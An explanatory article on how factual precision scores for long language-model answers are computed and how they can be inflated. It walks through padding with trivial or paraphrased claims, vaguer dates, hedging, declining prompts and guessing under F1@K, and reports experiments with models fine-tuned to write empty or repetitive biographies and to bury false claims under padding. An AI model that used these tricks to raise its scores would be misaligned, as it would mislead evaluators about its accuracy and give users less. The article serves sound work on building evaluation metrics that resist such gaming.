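# Inflating factual precision scores with trivial, vague or repeated claims

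## How a factual precision score is computed

Factual precision is the share of the claims in a text that a chosen source of evidence, such as Wikipedia, supports. Researchers use it to score long answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" wouldn't show how much of it is true. A program splits the answer into short claims, checks each one and reports the percentage that the evidence supports.

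A factual precision score can be high because the answer gets its details right, or because it contains hardly anything that could be wrong. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with the French footballer Adil Rami. They first asked a language model for his biography in the ordinary way. The answer covered his position, his physical style of play, a move to AC Milan and some charity work, and it scored 81.5%. They then asked for something tautological and easily verifiable about Rami, repeated in paraphrase. The resulting text, which said that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league, scored 100%.

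Anyone who had heard of Rami would learn nothing from the second text. It is an example of padding, which means adding claims that are almost sure to pass and that tell the reader little or nothing. Going through the computation step by step shows why padding raises the score.

### Extracting and checking the claims

Jiang and colleagues call the procedure decompose-then-verify, and *TriQua* (2026) still describes it as the dominant approach to checking long texts. Later work builds on the version called FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues designed for biographies (*FACTSCORE*, 2023).

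The first step is to extract claims from the answer. A program splits the answer into sentences and prompts a language model, with worked examples, to break each sentence into independent facts. The resulting short statements, called atomic claims, each contain one piece of information. Min and colleagues used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, for this step.

Some claims in their prompt's worked examples contain very little information. One example is a sentence about a producer and engineer who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift. Three of the ten claims drawn from it are that Nelson is an artist, that McGraw is an artist and that Swift is an artist. Another example, about the astronaut Michael Collins, is split into increasingly specific claims: he became an astronaut, he became one of the third group of astronauts, he became one of the third group selected,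 and so on until the claim includes NASA and 1963. If the last claim is true, all the others must be true too, yet each counts separately.

The program extracts claims one sentence at a time and then joins the lists, so repeated claims also stay in the combined list. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, two sentences about Adil Rami produce nine claims, including "Adil Rami is a football player" three times and "Adil Rami plays football" twice. Only the claim that he is a center-forward is false, so the two sentences score eight out of nine.

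The number of claims, which is the denominator of the score, also depends on the extraction method. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison by Wanner and colleagues in which one method extracted an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another extracted 32.9. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the same method extracted the claims for both.

For each claim, the automatic version of FActScore retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives them to a language model, along with the claim and the question "True or False?" One variant adds a second test, which hides the claim's words one at a time and estimates how likely each hidden word is, given the source text. In this variant, a claim must pass both tests to count as supported.

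Automatic checking estimates the overall score fairly well but is less reliable on individual claims. With the best variant for each model, the automatic score came within two percentage points of the score from human checkers, but the best variant differed between models. When ChatGPT checked claims from retrieved passages alone, most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support, and it gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 47.6%, compared with 42.5% from human checkers.

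### The definition and its assumptions

Write N for the number of claims extracted from an answer and S for the number of those that the evidence supports. The factual precision P of one answer is then

P = S / N

and the FActScore of a model is the average of P over all the prompts that the model answered.

Each answer gets its own percentage before the averaging, so an answer with five claims influences the model's score as much as one with fifty. The average covers only prompts that the model answered. If the model declines, for example by replying that it has no information about the person, that prompt is left out and doesn't lower the score.

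Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the definition:

- It is beyond debate whether the source supports a given claim.
- Every claim has equal weight.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia partly because the first and third assumptions hold reasonably well there, and they checked this. Two people labelled the same claims for a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the model. About 70% of the disagreements concerned claims that were debatable, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced one music video. Wikipedia also occasionally contradicts itself, as when it gave two different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See.

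Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on the source used to check it. Of 30 claims about little-known people that had failed a check against Wikipedia, three had support elsewhere on the web. A model can therefore lose points for a true but obscure fact, which adds a small incentive to stick to well-known facts.

Min and colleagues did not check the equal-weight assumption in a comparable way; they took it from earlier work on evaluating summaries. It is also the assumption that lets padding raise the score. Under equal weights, the year someone became queen and the fact that she was a person each count for exactly 1/N of the score. The definition does not account for how hard a claim was to know, how much it tells the reader, or whether it has already appeared. Jiang and colleagues give an extreme example, a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and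 gets a perfect score.

### The 2023 human study

Before automating the scoring, Min and colleagues had people do it by hand. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, across a range of nationalities and levels of fame, and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (a chatbot connected to a search engine) for a biography of each. Annotators corrected the machine-made lists of claims, merging claims in 34% of cases and splitting them in 18%. Other annotators, recruited as fact-checkers, then labelled every claim as Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. The whole process cost about $4 per biography.

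| System | FActScore | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% |

These scores are too old to describe current models, but they still show how the calculation works. For each system, the last four columns add up to 100%, allowing for rounding, and dividing the Supported figure by the share of prompts answered gives the FActScore. For ChatGPT, that is 50.0 divided by 0.858, or 58.3. If refusals counted as zero instead of being excluded, ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from about 16 points to about 8. Min and colleagues note that frequent refusals presumably improved the precision of ChatGPT and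 PerplexityAI.

Claims labeled Irrelevant stay in the denominator, so they lower a model's score just as false claims do. Removing them would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to roughly 85%.

One might hope that this label would catch padding, but annotators used it for something else. Some irrelevant claims were about the wrong subject altogether, often because PerplexityAI had copied unrelated search results. Others elaborated on an earlier claim that had turned out to be unsupported. A sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia listed several television programmes. Wikipedia confirmed her appearance in one of them, *ASAP*, so "ASAP is a TV show" counted as Supported. It did not confirm her appearance in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, so the claim that this is a TV show became Irrelevant. Of the four claims in that sentence that earned credit, two were about *ASAP* and told the reader nothing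 about Garcia. (The automatic version has no Irrelevant label at all and sorts claims only into supported and unsupported.)

The study did not test for padding, but two of its other results are relevant to it. Precision fell steeply as the people became more obscure, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT. In all three systems, later claims in an answer also failed more often than earlier ones. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies tend to open with facts like nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. Either way, a model that stopped after the opening would probably have scored higher.

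### What the authors warned about

Min and colleagues wrote in their definition of FActScore that it considers precision but not recall, which is how much of what a good answer should contain is actually there. A model that declines too often or produces fewer facts may therefore score higher, an effect they called undesirable. They advised reporting each score with the share of prompts on which the model abstained and the average number of claims per answer.

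Their example is a biography of Mary I of England. The text gives her parents, the annulment of their marriage, her exclusion from the line of succession, the accession of her half-brother Edward VI in 1547 and her own accession in July 1553. It omits how she returned to the line of succession and took the throne, which is arguably the main thing to explain about her. Precision is still high because an omission adds no claim that could be marked wrong.

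The two extra numbers matter in a follow-up by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), an automatic evaluation of 12 models on 500 more people. The results published with their *FActScore* software show similar precision for two small open models, 39.7% for Alpaca 7B and 38.9% for Vicuna 7B. But Alpaca made 17.4 claims per answer and Vicuna made 45.6, so Alpaca gave the reader about 7 supported claims per biography and Vicuna about 18. Vicuna also made more than twice as many unsupported claims, so which model is better depends on what the reader needs and can't be determined from the precision score alone.

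The software prints the answer rate and the claim count next to the score, and by default it also lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten claims. Ten paraphrases of one fact raise the claim count as much as ten different facts do, so reporting these numbers makes short answers and frequent refusals easier to detect than padding.

### Later scores of the same kind

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, rewrites vague references so that each claim stands alone, and filters out irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number", and that it split a single remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a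 place".

Song and colleagues built VeriScore as an alternative. It extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false, which leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. It uses the neighbouring sentences to make each claim understandable by itself. Its score, F1@K, combines precision with a measure of recall based on the number of supported claims.

AI companies use the procedure too. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the relevant factual claims in each answer and then check them in batches of ten with a web browser. On the prompts taken from FActScore, OpenAI measured error rates of 3.7% of claims for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for o3 when the models answered without browsing. With browsing, the rates fell to 1.0% and 5.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 scores because Min and colleagues used a different grader, but error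 rates have clearly fallen a lot since then.

For answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI roughly followed Min and colleagues' recommendation. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic* gives the number of correct claims per answer alongside the error rate. The figures are 7.2 correct claims and 4.5% errors for gpt-5-thinking, and 7.7 and 12.7% for o3. The newer model made slightly fewer correct claims. Because the chart includes the count, however, readers can work out that wrong claims fell from about 1.1 per answer to about 0.3, so shorter answers cannot account for most of the improvement.

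OpenAI has since varied what it reports. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August update, gives the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports how often an answer contains any error and how often the model repeats the specific error a user had flagged, but it gives no claim-level rate. Counting whole answers removes the incentive to dilute one mistake with many safe claims, because an answer with an error counts the same however many true claims it contains. A short or vague answer still has fewer chances to go wrong.

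## What the formulas reward, worked out in numbers

Suppose a language model writes a biography with 20 claims, and Wikipedia supports 12 of them. The biography's factual precision is 12/20, or 0.60, close to ChatGPT's score in the 2023 study. The model can raise this score in several ways without any more information about the person, and the formula gives the gain from each.

### Adding and removing claims

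The most direct way to raise the score is to pad the biography with claims that are sure to pass the check, such as "she is a person". If the model adds 20 of these, 32 of the 40 claims are supported and the biography scores 0.80. The eight false claims remain but make up a smaller share of the total.

An answer with F false claims reaches a precision of T when padding with true claims brings its total to F / (1 − T). To reach 0.90, the biography needs 8 / 0.10 = 80 claims, so the model must add 60. To reach 0.99, it would have to add 780. Short answers need much less padding. An answer with two false claims out of five goes from 0.60 to 0.80 with five additions. Because FActScore averages over answers, that gain counts as much as the same gain on the long biography.

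The model could also delete six of its eight false claims, which would raise the biography's score to 12/14, or 0.86. This is a higher score than it would get by adding 20 trivial claims, and it helps the reader because only errors are removed. However, the model has to know which claims are false. Usually it is only more or less confident in each claim, so it will delete some true ones too.

A simple rule covers both adding and deleting. Let q be the chance that the evidence supports a new claim. Adding the claim changes expected precision from S/N to (S + q)/(N + 1), where S is the expected number of supported claims if the model is unsure about the existing ones as well. Multiplying out, the new value is higher exactly when

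q > S/N = P

Adding a claim therefore raises expected precision only if the claim's chance of passing exceeds the answer's current precision, P, while deleting a claim raises expected precision if that claim's chance of passing is below P.

In the example, a claim with a 70% chance of passing raises the score, and one with a 50% chance lowers it. The threshold is higher for more accurate models. At the 3.7% error rate that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking, a new claim needs more than a 96.3% chance of passing to raise the score. A detail that is 95% likely to be right would lower the score, although many readers would want it. Trivial claims clear the threshold at any level of accuracy, but they raise the score less as accuracy rises, because there are fewer errors to dilute.

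Taken to its limit, the rule favors very short answers. Under the bare formula, expected precision is the average of the claims' chances of passing, so it is highest when the answer contains only the claim the model is surest of, or any number of equally sure ones. FActScore also leaves refusals out of the average, so a model raises its expected score by declining any prompt on which it expects to do worse than its own average.

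### Making claims vaguer

Vagueness can raise precision without changing the number of claims. "He was born on 4 May 1974" and "He was born in the 1970s" can each count as one claim. The exact date entails the decade, which means that if the date is true, the decade must be true as well. The decade is therefore at least as likely to pass. Replacing a claim that has chance q with a vaguer one that has chance q′ changes expected precision by

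(q′ − q) / N

and with a reliable checker this is never negative. A new claim has to beat the precision of the whole answer, but a vague replacement only has to beat the claim it replaces.

Suppose four of the eight false claims in the biography are wrong dates that fall in the right decade. If the model gives only the decades, all four claims become true and precision rises to 16/20, or 0.80. Making four dates vaguer raises precision as much as adding 20 trivial claims, and a reader is less likely to notice the vaguer dates.

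Leaving out details also raises the expected score. Under VeriScore, a claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports everything in it. Song and colleagues give the example that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, which they divide into the founding, the year and the place. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, the whole claim would pass 73% of the time. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA" would pass 90% of the time and earn the same point.

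The extraction method can weaken this incentive. FActScore may split a sentence into increasingly specific claims, as with Michael Collins. If only the year is wrong, the most specific claim fails but the others still earn credit, so a model loses less by attempting the detail.

Researchers still use the plain formula. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with synthetic text, scores answers by dividing supported claims by total claims. It notes that more specific claims create more opportunities for checking, and it reports the average number of claims beside the score. Readers could use that average to spot a model that makes fewer claims, but not one that gives decades instead of dates. Partial credit would address vagueness more directly. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives less than full marks for an imprecise answer, such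 as the correct genus but not the species.

A checker may also not accept a vague claim. Song and colleagues list claims that their checker did not accept because they were too vague or too broad to verify. One was that missiles travel through the atmosphere for most or all of their flight, without specifying which missiles. Another was that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a changing world. "Born in the 1970s" doesn't have this problem, because any source that gives the birth date shows whether it is true. Vagueness probably helps a score most when a claim is imprecise about a detail but still clear about what would make it true.

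### Hedging

A hedge is wording such as "may have" or "possibly" that weakens a claim. Suppose the model hedges exactly the eight false claims in the biography and states the other 12 plainly. The score then depends on what the software does with hedges:

- If the extractor drops hedged claims, 12 claims remain and all of them pass. Precision is 12/12, or 1.00.
- If the extractor strips the hedge, "she may have studied in Paris" becomes "she studied in Paris". All eight claims fail, and precision stays at 12/20, or 0.60.
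- If the extractor keeps the hedge, the checker may accept all eight, because it is hard to refute that someone may have studied in Paris. Precision is 20/20, or 1.00.

Dropping hedged claims is fair to a model that flags its real doubts, but it lets a model exempt any claim from checking by adding one word. Stripping the hedge prevents this but misrepresents the text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that every claim extracted from a true text must also be true. Stripping the hedge breaks this requirement, because "She may have studied in Paris" can be reasonable to write about someone who never did. Keeping the hedge meets the requirement but produces a claim that almost no evidence could count against.

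It isn't obvious which treatment a given tool will apply. VeriScore's extraction prompt excludes hypotheticals, giving "would be" and the subjunctive as examples, but it is unclear whether this covers "may have". People disagree about such wording too. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to check a claim about traits, including eye color, that "can be chosen". According to the evidence, parents "could" in theory select embryos for such traits. Two annotators accepted the claim, and the third called it inconclusive because the evidence did not show that anyone actually can.

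FActScore's software tends to accept a claim when the checking model's reply gives no clear verdict. If the reply contains neither "true" nor "false", the code that Min (2023) published counts the claim as supported unless the reply includes "not", "cannot", "unknown" or "information". A reply of "It is possible" would therefore give the claim full credit.

### FActScore's length penalty

*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the FActScore software lowers the scores of very short answers because an answer with a single correct fact would otherwise score 100%, more than a long answer that is 99% accurate.

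The penalty depends on the number of claims N and a setting called gamma, which is 10 by default. In Min's code, an answer with more than ten claims keeps its full score. For any other answer, the code multiplies precision by

exp(1 − 10/N)

where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The factor is about 0.0001 for one claim, 0.37 for five and 0.78 for eight. For ten claims the exponent is zero, so the factor is exactly 1. (*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps* prints the formula as exp((1 − gamma)/N), which would give a ten-claim answer a factor of 0.41, but the package code doesn't do this.)

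Ten trivial claims therefore incur no penalty and score 1.00. Below ten claims, the penalty even increases the gain from padding. An answer with three supported claims out of five scores 0.60 × 0.37, or 0.22. If the model adds five trivial truths, eight of the ten claims are supported and the score rises to 0.80. The padding adds 0.58 to the score, compared with 0.20 without the penalty.

Min and colleagues write that ten claims correspond to roughly two sentences, and that the penalty usually doesn't change the ranking of systems unless some of them always give overly short answers. Users can turn the penalty off by setting gamma to 0, and by default the software also returns the score without it. The penalty doesn't apply to answers from which the code extracts no claims, because the code leaves them out of the average. An empty answer therefore doesn't affect the average, even though an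 answer with one true claim scores almost zero.

### F1@K

A penalty that ends at ten claims can't separate a thin answer from a full one. VeriScore's F1@K, which Song and colleagues took over from SAFE, tries to do so by adding recall to precision. Since there is no complete list of what each answer should contain, it uses a number instead. K is the number of supported claims at which an answer gets full recall:

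P = S / N

R = S / K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two values. An answer without any supported claims scores 0 and still counts toward the average across answers, so a refusal now lowers that average.

S is a plain count here, as in Song and colleagues' published definition. Their earlier preprint divides this count by the number of claims, which must be a mistake, because recall could then never exceed 1/K, or about 3% for K = 32. The preprint reports recall as high as 89.8% at that K.

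As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies. Putting S/N for P and S/K for R gives

F1@K = 2(S/N)(S/K) / (S/N + S/K) = 2S / (N + K)

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per response in each domain, which gave 32 for LongFact, a collection of prompts on 38 topics. With K = 32, the biography scores 24/52, or 0.46. After 20 trivial additions, it has 32 supported claims out of 40 and scores 64/72, or 0.89. The additions raise the score by 0.43 under F1@K, compared with 0.20 under plain precision, because they increase recall as well as precision.

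| Version of the biography | Claims (N) | Supported (S) | Precision | F1@K, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 20 trivial truths added | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 60 trivial truths added | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Six false claims deleted | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Four wrong dates made vague | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Eight false claims hedged, then dropped | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
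| Eight false claims hedged, hedge stripped | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Eight false claims hedged, then accepted | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Ten trivial claims and nothing else | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 32 trivial claims and nothing else | 32 | 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F1@K fixes the problem it was designed for, since ten trivial claims no longer get a perfect score and an answer can't score well just by being short. But ten trivial claims still score slightly higher than the original biography, which has 12 supported claims, and 32 trivial claims score 1.00. Deleting six false claims adds only 0.06 to the score.

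Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors longer outputs. Their example is FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers, where K was 4. GPT-4o made 3.4 claims per answer and tended to keep to the point, while Claude 3 Haiku made 5.5 and offered more extra information. Across all answers, the checker supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Haiku's, yet GPT-4o scored 58.2 on F1@K and Haiku scored 77.9. Some of this gap comes from averaging precision answer by answer, which puts Haiku ahead by 75.3% to 67.9%, but the difference in recall is much larger, at 89.0% to 55.0%. Haiku's extra information may well have been useful to readers, so the example is evidence that F1@K rewards length, not that Haiku was padding.

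### When guessing pays

F1@K also changes which new claims are worth adding. While S is below K, a claim with chance q of passing changes the expected score from 2S/(N + K) to 2(S + q)/(N + 1 + K). The score goes up when

q > S / (N + K)

which is half the current F1@K. For the original biography the threshold is 12/52, or 0.23, compared with 0.60 under plain precision.

A model can therefore raise its F1@K by adding claims that are probably false. Suppose it adds ten guesses to the biography, each with a 30% chance of being right. On average, three are supported and seven are not, so the biography now has 15 supported claims out of 30. Its precision falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but its F1@K rises from 0.46 to 0.48.

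F1 scores in general have this property. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) studied it for classifiers, programs that decide which items should get a certain label. They proved that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by labeling every item whose probability is at least half of the best F1 the classifier can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, and it is lowest for the weakest classifiers. A classifier that can't tell the items apart gets its best F1 by labeling all of them, which Lipton and colleagues consider undesirable.

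The same thing happens with claims. If every claim a model could make had a 20% chance of passing, 20 claims would score about 0.15 and 100 claims about 0.30, even though expected precision would be 0.20 in both cases.

Unlike the F1 used for classifiers, F1@K can be inflated by padding. A classifier is scored against a fixed set of correct items, each counted once. F1@K sets only a target number of supported claims, K, so a repeated statement that someone is a person counts as much toward that target as a new claim about her career.

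Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and F1@K equals 2P/(P + 1), which depends only on precision. The threshold for a new claim then returns to about P. When the padded biography has 31 supported claims out of 39, a new claim needs a chance above 0.44 of being supported to raise the expected score. With one more supported claim, the threshold rises to about 0.80. Guessing then no longer helps, but trivial truths still help a little, and 40 more of them would raise the score from 0.89 to 0.95.

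### What the arithmetic can't show

These calculations take each claim's chance of passing as given and assume that a model can choose which claims to add, delete, make vaguer or hedge. They can't show whether real models do any of this, or how often real checkers accept the result.

Shorter answers don't always have higher precision. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a training method that favors answers whose claims recur when the model answers the same question several times. A comparison model, trained to prefer the shortest answer, made very few claims, but its FActScore precision was still poor. The software's length penalty may explain part of that result if it was active. But precision can be poor even without the penalty, because a shorter answer has higher expected precision only if the missing claims were less likely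 to pass than the ones that remain, and choosing answers by length alone doesn't ensure that.

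## Adversarial tests: scoring text written to be trivial or repetitive

Padding raises precision only if real models can write claims that are almost sure to pass and real checkers accept them. Jiang and colleagues trained two language models to write nearly empty biographies in order to test Core, a filter that discards trivial and repeated claims before scoring. The scores without Core show how much padding alone can raise precision.

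### Training models to write padding

Jiang and colleagues selected 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages, closely following Min and colleagues' method. They sorted candidates into four levels of fame and four groups of continents, then sampled evenly from the 16 combinations, so obscure people count as much as famous ones. They set aside about a tenth of the people for testing.

Next, they wrote two short texts by hand about each of five people from the original FActScore data. Each uninformative text has seven to nine sentences that are true of almost anyone, such as "Adil Rami can move", "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight" and "Song Kang won't live forever". Each repetitive text has 20 sentences that reword roughly one fact. The one about Emmett Skilton repeats that he comes from New Zealand, with versions such as "Emmett Skilton's natal place is New Zealand" and "Emmett Skilton first saw the light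 of day in New Zealand".

Jiang and colleagues also wanted the repetitive style to include listing every alternative for an uncertain fact. For example, someone who didn't see a coin land can write that it came up heads and also that it came up tails. One of the two claims must be true, so the pair scores 50%, which raises the precision of an answer only if the rest of it scores below 50%. The five published examples contain no such lists.

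With these examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote five more texts per person in each style. Jiang and colleagues then used these texts to fine-tune (train further) both Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019. The training prompt was the ordinary FActScore request for a biography, so the models learned to answer it with padding.

### Scores for the padded texts

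The table gives factual precision without the Core filter. The "ordinary" column shows Mistral's scores before the extra training, and GPT-2 has no such baseline. "Finer extraction" is FActScore with a prompt by Wanner and colleagues that splits text into smaller claims.

| Topic and scoring method | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
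|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 35.4% |
| Biographies, finer extraction | 53.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 40.5% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 49.5% | 39.5% |

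On biographies, both kinds of padding raised Mistral's FActScore by more than 20 points. The gains were similar with finer extraction and slightly smaller when SAFE checked the claims against search results. GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 82.2%, 28 points higher than Mistral's unpadded biographies.

GPT-2 did badly with repetition, however. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model can repeat a true fact about a person only if it has learned something about them. Unlike "he has a name", a claim such as "he is from New Zealand" isn't true of everyone. If a model has a 35% chance of picking a correct fact, 20 rewordings of that fact have an expected precision of 35%, the same as a single sentence, because they are either all true or all false. Repetition therefore helps only if the model can identify which of its facts is most likely to be true. GPT-2's repetitive texts about places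 are an exception, at 80.7%, perhaps because a place's name often shows what kind of place it is.

Even Mistral's uninformative biographies fell 17 points short of a perfect score. Wikipedia rarely states that someone can move or has weight, so the checker may have rejected some of these claims as unsupported. The trained model may also have included some substantive claims that were false.

The gains were much smaller outside biographies. The culture and geography prompts came from *WildHallucinations* (2024), a benchmark of things real users ask about, and the medical prompts came from a collection of questions written by experts. Under FActScore and SAFE, Mistral's uninformative text scored between 83% and 89% on every topic. The scores for its ordinary text varied much more, from 54.0% on biographies to 83.4% on medicine. The gain therefore depended mostly on how low the ordinary score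 was. In medicine, the gain was only 0.2 points for uninformative text and 3.9 for repetitive text.

VeriScore, a newer scoring method, resisted the attack in an extra test, in which Jiang and colleagues used its extraction method to score Mistral's texts on the geography prompts. Without the Core filter, ordinary text scored 78.7%, repetitive text 78.9% and uninformative text only 67.4%. The researchers describe the overall result as similar to the one with FActScore, but that holds only with the Core filter. VeriScore is designed to skip claims that evidence can't settle, and its checker tends to reject vague ones, which may explain the drop. The test covered one topic and one model, so it is weak evidence that VeriScore resists trivial claims in general, especially ones that are easy to verify, such as "Cambridge is a university."

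### Hiding false claims behind padding

A person would notice at once that a biography was all padding. In their second experiment, Jiang and colleagues added padding to the end of a biography with real content but many errors.

The researchers started with Mistral's ordinary biographies, which they called clean, and extracted the claims that FActScore had marked as supported. They randomly selected each claim with a probability of one half and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the selected claims to be false. GPT-4o then merged all the claims back into a readable text, and the researchers appended sentences from the models they had trained to write padding.

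| Text | Score with uninformative sentences | Score with repetitive sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Clean biography | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Corrupted, nothing added | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Corrupted, 2 sentences added | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Corrupted, 4 sentences added | 52.4% | 52.0% |
| Corrupted, 6 sentences added | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Corrupted, 8 sentences added | 55.8% | 55.3% |
| Corrupted, 10 sentences added | 57.0% | 56.2% |

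Adding six uninformative sentences or eight repetitive ones was enough to raise the corrupted biography's score above the clean one's. The increase is about what the formula predicts. If a biography has 28 claims and a precision of 47.7%, adding ten claims that each have an 83% chance of passing raises its precision to 57.0%.

The corruption itself lowered the score by only 6.3 points, which is surprisingly little for a procedure that falsifies half of the true claims. This is probably because the new text was built only from supported claims, so the clean biography's errors disappeared as the new ones were added. The 6.3-point drop therefore understates how many true statements the corruption removed.

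On culture and entertainment, the corrupted text needed far more padding than on biographies. It started at 72.4%, against 81.5% for the clean text. It reached 81.3% with 40 uninformative sentences and 82.2% with 50, an amount most readers would notice. The padding was only slightly more precise than the clean text, so at that precision, overtaking the clean version takes about 1.3 added claims for every existing one, compared with about 0.2 for biographies.

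These experiments prove that padding can raise the scores, but not how often it does so in normal use. Jiang and colleagues generated the texts specifically to be trivial or repetitive, using models that are now old. They also used Mistral-7B to extract and check the claims, although its scores correlated closely (0.95) with those from GPT-3.5 on the original FActScore data. Padding that passes only 83% of the time would lower a current model's score, because current models make far fewer errors. A stronger model would probably write padding that passes more often, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test one.

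### Trivial and repeated claims that nobody intended

Ordinary text contains some repetition too. Jiang and colleagues had an annotator rate 40 normal Mistral answers from the four topics. Repetitiveness averaged 2.83, where 3 meant that a few facts recur in different forms and slightly affect the flow. Triviality averaged 1.60. The sample was small and not random. The researchers chose texts from which Core had removed either many claims or few.

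Claim extraction can add repetition that isn't in the text. Jiang and colleagues print the 80 claims extracted from a normal Mistral answer about North Sentinel Island. The answer first calls the island uninhabited, then describes the people who live there. The false statement becomes one claim, but the list states four times that the Sentinelese are a people or a group of people, which the answer mentions only in passing. The list also includes "In the 1970s" and "Despite the risks", which aren't claims.

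Rewriting sentences so that their claims can be understood on their own can also add repetition. Some methods add missing context to each sentence, such as who "he" is, before they extract claims. *DnDScore* (2024), a paper on combining these two steps, notes that this rewriting adds information to the original sentence. If it adds the same background fact to several sentences, that fact could count each time. Suppose a biography has ten sentences about a film director, and the rewriting calls him an American director in each one. The extractor may then produce ten claims that he is American, although the original text mentions it once.

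Rewriting before extraction produced the most claims of the orders that *DnDScore* compared. It is hard to tell from this comparison how much repetition contributes to a score, because rewriting also adds context that makes claims easier to check. Rewriting after extraction left the number of claims the same as with no rewriting, but FActScore was still almost 13% higher.

Song and colleagues saw similar problems when they compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's. They sampled 15 texts from each of eight datasets and asked three raters to choose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and 19 of those were marginal. The examples of "3.2 is a number" and the four overlapping claims about Longwood House come from the raters' comments. Song and colleagues warn that such overlaps can disproportionately affect the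 final score.

However, the raters didn't see SAFE's final output. To save time and money, Song and colleagues skipped its last step, which removes irrelevant claims. That step might have removed "3.2 is a number", though they also found that it sometimes removes claims worth checking.

Researchers who build extractors now treat duplicates as a defect. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) grades extractors on uniqueness as one criterion. An extractor gets a zero for uniqueness if it lists the claims that Microsoft released an AI chatbot, that Google released one, and that both companies did.

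Exact and near duplicates also seem to be uncommon in the output of newer extractors. *CREDENCE* (2026) counts two claims as duplicates if their embeddings, numerical representations of their meaning, have a similarity above 0.92. Around that threshold, no model had a rate of redundant claims above about 4% on its main benchmark. At a looser threshold of 0.80, the rate rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, but many of the extra matches were mistakes; the measure could treat "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" as duplicates. A strict threshold avoids such mistakes but probably misses overlaps like the ones about Longwood House, where one claim follows from another but is worded differently and says much less.

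Answers can contain filler even when an extractor's output has little duplication. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of methods meant to make models more accurate, found that VeriScore gives credit for supported claims even if they are irrelevant or repeated. For nearly every method, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies (36% to 46%) contained filler claims. For methods that write long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general prompts.

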